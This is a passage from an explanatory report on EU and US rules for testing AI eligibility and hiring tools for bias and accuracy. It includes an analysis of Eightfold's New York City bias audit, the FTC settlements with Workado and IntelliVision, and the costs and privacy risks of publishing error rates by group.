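The same regulation lets both providers and users of AI process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The recitals give eligibility tools for public permits as an example of where bias can arise. This permission may help agencies like those in Sweden that were unsure which methods data protection law allowed, although the regulation does not require users of a system to test for bias.

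### What US law requires

The United States has no general equivalent of the EU's duty to declare accuracy, and the federal government has been moving away from disparate-impact rules. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing them (Executive Order 14281). In December 2025, the Department of Justice removed them from its civil rights regulations for organisations that receive its funding. Workers can still sue employers over disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute.

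Federal agencies have separate duties when they use AI themselves. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, classes AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or their access to important government services. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. The memorandum gave them a year to adopt these practices. It does not prescribe a false-exclusion rate for each group or require agencies to publish one.

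Health care has a more specific rule, the 2024 ban on discrimination by tools that support decisions about patients. La Cava, Cohen and Aysola (2026), in *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act*, explain that health organisations had to comply by May 2025 and are responsible even for tools that another company developed. But the rule requires regular monitoring only of tools that use characteristics such as race or sex as inputs. The hospital algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for illness did not use race, so this monitoring would not have covered it. La Cava and colleagues add that the rule may encourage developers to remove these characteristics just to avoid monitoring, even if doing so makes the tool less accurate or less fair.

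US law also restricts separate thresholds for each group. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A public agency that set thresholds by race would face the courts' strictest form of constitutional review. The law is less clear in health care. La Cava and colleagues argue that group-specific thresholds may sometimes be needed there to minimise disparate impact, but that developers may fear breaking the law whichever design they choose.

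### A New York City hiring audit

Some local laws require companies to report results by group, but the results may not show false exclusions. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. Eightfold AI's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026) is unusually detailed. Eightfold sells software that rates how well candidates match a job's requirements, with a score of up to five stars. Eightfold ran the tests itself, and an outside firm, BABL AI, audited them and passed the software.

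The audit calculates each group's "scoring rate", the share of its members who scored at or above the overall median. Dividing this by the highest group's rate gives an impact ratio, which the audit compares with the 0.80 limit in the four-fifths rule. Hispanic women had the highest rate, at 70.5%. Asian women had one of the lowest, at 62.1%, which gives a ratio of 0.88.

These figures cannot show how many qualified people received low scores, because the audit did not establish who was qualified. Suppose 650 of every 1,000 Asian women were qualified for the jobs they applied for. At the published rate, 621 of those 1,000 scored at or above the median. The table shows the smallest and largest numbers of qualified women who could have scored below it.

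| | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, at or above the median | 621 | 271 |
| Unqualified, at or above the median | 0 | 350 |
| Qualified, below the median | 29 | 379 |
| Share of qualified women below the median | 4.5% | 58% |
| Impact ratio | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Employers decide whom to interview, so a score below the median does not necessarily mean rejection. But if an employer used the median as its threshold, the false-exclusion rate for these women could be anywhere from 4.5% to 58% without changing the audit result. To narrow the range, someone would have to review a random sample of candidates from each group, including those with low scores.

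The audit also leaves out most of the candidates. It excludes about 75 million records, or 76% of the total, because the candidate's gender was unknown, and nearly 86 million because their race or ethnicity was unknown. More than 60% of every listed group reached the median, although a median normally divides people in half. Many candidates may share the median score, because the software awards only whole and half stars. Alternatively, people who did not declare their gender may have scored lower than those who did. If that were the whole explanation, only about 46% of the people who did not declare their gender would have reached the median.

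Eightfold acknowledges that the audit does not certify its software as free of bias. The ratios are some evidence that the software does not heavily favour one large group over another, and few companies publish as much. But the law requires selection rates, and a company can comply fully without finding out whether its software rejects qualified people.

### Penalties for false accuracy claims

US companies can face legal action for advertising an accuracy they cannot support. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against Workado, which sold software for detecting AI-written text. According to the Federal Register (2025), Workado claimed an accuracy of over 98% across all types of text from generative AI programs. The FTC alleged that independent testing on general-purpose content found 53%. That is an error rate of 47%, compared with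 the less than 2% that Workado's claim implied. Tossing a coin would be right about 50% of the time.

The FTC alleged that the developers had trained or fine-tuned the model to classify only academic writing, although the company marketed it for much wider use. Eligibility classifiers can likewise fail when an agency uses them on people unlike those in the developer's test.

Workado settled, and the FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. The FTC lists four requirements:

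1. Workado may not make claims about how well its detection products work unless the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them at the time.
2. It must keep that evidence.
3. It must email eligible customers about the settlement.
4. It must send the FTC a compliance report after one year and then annually for three more years.

The second case concerned differences between groups. IntelliVision claimed that its facial recognition software, sold for home security systems, had "zero gender or racial bias". The FTC alleged in December 2024 that the company had no evidence for this, or for its claim to have one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. Quartz found a company fact sheet that put the accuracy "as high as +99%", which sets no lower limit.

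The final order forbids IntelliVision from misrepresenting the software's accuracy or how it performs for different genders, ethnicities and skin tones. The FTC also requires the company to have competent and reliable testing behind any claim about accuracy or lack of bias. The order lasts 20 years, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

Neither case concerned an eligibility decision, and both ended in settlements, so no court ruled on the allegations. The orders restrict only what the companies claim, so neither company has to publish error rates for each group, and either could comply without testing anything if it made no claims about accuracy. An agency buying an eligibility classifier could still write the same standard into its contract and reject any accuracy figure that comes without supporting test results.

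### The case against publishing so much detail

Small groups create a privacy problem. Suppose a statement reports that an office wrongly refused all six eligible members of a group in one town. Anyone who knows one of the six can tell that this person applied, qualified and was refused. Deleting the group's row may not help, because readers may be able to recover its figures by subtracting the other groups' figures from the total.

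The office could combine several years of results, or publish a range and give the exact counts to an independent auditor. It should not merge the group with a larger one, because that would hide the gap. If it has to withhold a figure, it can still say that it tested the group and explain why the result is missing. EU law makes outside checks harder, because organisations that process sensitive data to detect bias are not allowed to give other parties access to it. Auditors may have to design tests for the agency to run, as Lighthouse Reports did in Amsterdam.

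Agencies also worry that publication will help people cheat, which was the Swedish agency's reason for withholding its newer data. The objection is strongest for the details of how a fraud detector works. Publishing a high false-inclusion rate could also encourage cheats by showing that they are unlikely to be caught. But knowing the false-exclusion rate for group B does not help anyone fake an application. Eightfold published results for 14 combinations of gender and ethnicity without revealing how its software calculates a score. A fraud team could reasonably publish its false-exclusion rates and show the threshold and false-inclusion rates only to an auditor.

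The time a review takes is a more serious difficulty. In its estimate for its 2024 rule, the US health department assumed that an organisation could review all its decision tools for discrimination in one hour. La Cava and colleagues note that reviewing a single kidney-function model with two variables took ten months. They also examined nearly 199,000 emergency admissions to a Boston hospital, divided into 270 groups by sex, race, age and language. They calculated that only about 65% of the groups were large enough to reliably detect a difference as big as that between 20% and 50%, and only 20% of the groups were large enough to detect one between 40% and 50%.

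An agency can reduce the staff time needed by testing the most consequential systems first and choosing a few groups where it has reason to expect errors. If each review took an hour, the 5,030 reviews in the invented statement would take three people about a year. Testing 500 people from each group would take one person about seven months and would still put group B's false-exclusion rate between about 12% and 19%. The larger test mainly gives a more precise rate for group A, which has few wrongful refusals.

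Small organisations may need outside help even with a test of that size. La Cava and colleagues propose a standard guide to compliance, affordable technical assistance and possibly a legal "safe harbor". A safe harbor would also address the fear that a published gap will be used in a lawsuit, but regulators would have to limit the protection to organisations that repair the gap as well as report it.
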